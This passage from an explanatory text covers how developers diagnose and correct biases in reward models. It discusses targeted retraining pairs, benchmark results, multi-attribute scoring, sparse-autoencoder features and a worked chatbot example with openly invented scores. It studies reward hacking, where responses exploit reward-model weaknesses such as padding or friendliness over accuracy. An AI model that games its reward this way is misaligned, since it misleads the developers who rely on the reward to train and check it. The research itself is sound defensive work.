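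Of the three methods, this one comes closest to separating a flaw from an acceptable trade-off, because its test for bias includes human preferences. It still can't show that the named behaviour is the flaw. If a person prefers a blunt but correct answer to a wrong one that expresses uncertainty, rewarding expressed uncertainty may still be right in general, and the reward model's only flaw may be its failure to detect the error. The human preference may also be mistaken.

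A developer can't fix such a bias by adjusting a weight, since the reward model has no separate weight for padding. He, Wu and colleagues instead trained the model further on new comparisons. They took pairs of responses that people had ranked and added a feature they suspected the model of overvaluing, such as padding, to the worse response. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o judged that the other response was still better, and mixed the kept pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. To measure the effect of extra training alone, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

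The table gives average scores on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models fall for responses that exploit their weaknesses:

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced most of the improvement. The targeted pairs made more difference on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where RM-Mistral's score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with them and only to 70.1 without them. Its score on a general test of judgment fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2. These results suggest that the explanations identified some real weaknesses, though the researchers did not compare the pairs based on these explanations with pairs based on a simple guess, such as that the reward model likes long answers.

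### Reward models with a score for each attribute

Some reward models do have named components, because they predict a separate score for each attribute of a response. A formula or another network then combines the scores into a total. ArmoRM, for example, predicts 19 interpretable scores, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Developers train such models on detailed ratings instead of simple preferences. The HelpSteer2 data that Jiang and colleagues used include ratings on five aspects of each response.

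If the formula is a weighted sum, reward decomposition applies again. Here are invented scores for two replies to the customer who asked about her parcel. The first warns that crowds may delay the robot, and the second cheerfully promises delivery at three o'clock.

| | Accuracy (weight 2) | Friendliness (weight 1) | Brevity (weight 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of a delay | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.45 |
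| Promises three o'clock | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.55 |
| Weighted difference, promise minus warning | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The promise wins because it is friendlier and shorter, which together outweigh its lower accuracy. If the customer says she would have preferred the warning, and the other weights are right, the accuracy weight must be above 2.33. The dominance check also works, but if no non-negative weights could satisfy an objection, the cause may now be either a missing attribute or a wrong score.

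A wrong score is a more serious possibility here than on the plaza, because people could count the robot's near-misses, while a network's accuracy score is itself a judgment. If the promise deserved 0.5 for accuracy instead of 0.6, its total would be 2.35 and the warning would win without any change to the weights. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that splitting a reward into attributes doesn't explain why a response received a particular attribute score. The developer can at least have people check each score separately, since it is easier to agree on whether a delivery estimate was accurate than on how much accuracy should count.

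The weights may also vary. In ArmoRM, a second network sets them for each prompt, so a customer's objection about parcels doesn't directly limit the weights for a medical question. Before applying a judgment to other prompts, the developer should check that their weights are similar to those for the original prompt.

Reliable attribute scores are hard to obtain because detailed ratings cost more than simple preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines a single overall score with attribute scores in one model. In its experiments, the attribute scores reduced reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, but weak attribute scores limited the system's performance. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) notes that multi-attribute reward models need extensive training for particular goals. It proposes giving an ordinary language model a few relevant examples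 and having it compare responses on attributes the user defines. A developer who suspects that an attribute is missing might use this approach to test it before collecting thousands of ratings.

Another approach finds components inside the network instead of naming them in advance. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) convert a reward model's internal activity into a large set of features, each meant to represent one concept, with only a few active at a time. The final score is a weighted combination of these features, so a developer can compare two responses feature by feature and adjust a feature's influence. This could expose a preference that nobody thought to list. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents and decide whether the reward should depend on it.

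Contributions that add up to a reward model's score may not predict how the score would change if something were altered. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for examining reward models, splits scores into contributions from the network's internal parts. On two reward models in practical use, these contributions did not predict which parts were causally important. This finding is about internal parts, not attribute scores, but it is a good reason to test a decomposition by changing the response and scoring it again.

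In the parcel example, a developer could edit the promise to make it more accurate and score it again. If the accuracy score rises by 0.1 and nothing else changes, the total should rise by 0.2. But if the network scores any mention of delays as unfriendly and lowers the friendliness score by 0.2, the total won't change. Raising the accuracy weight would then make the chatbot more accurate, but only by compensating for a faulty friendliness score.
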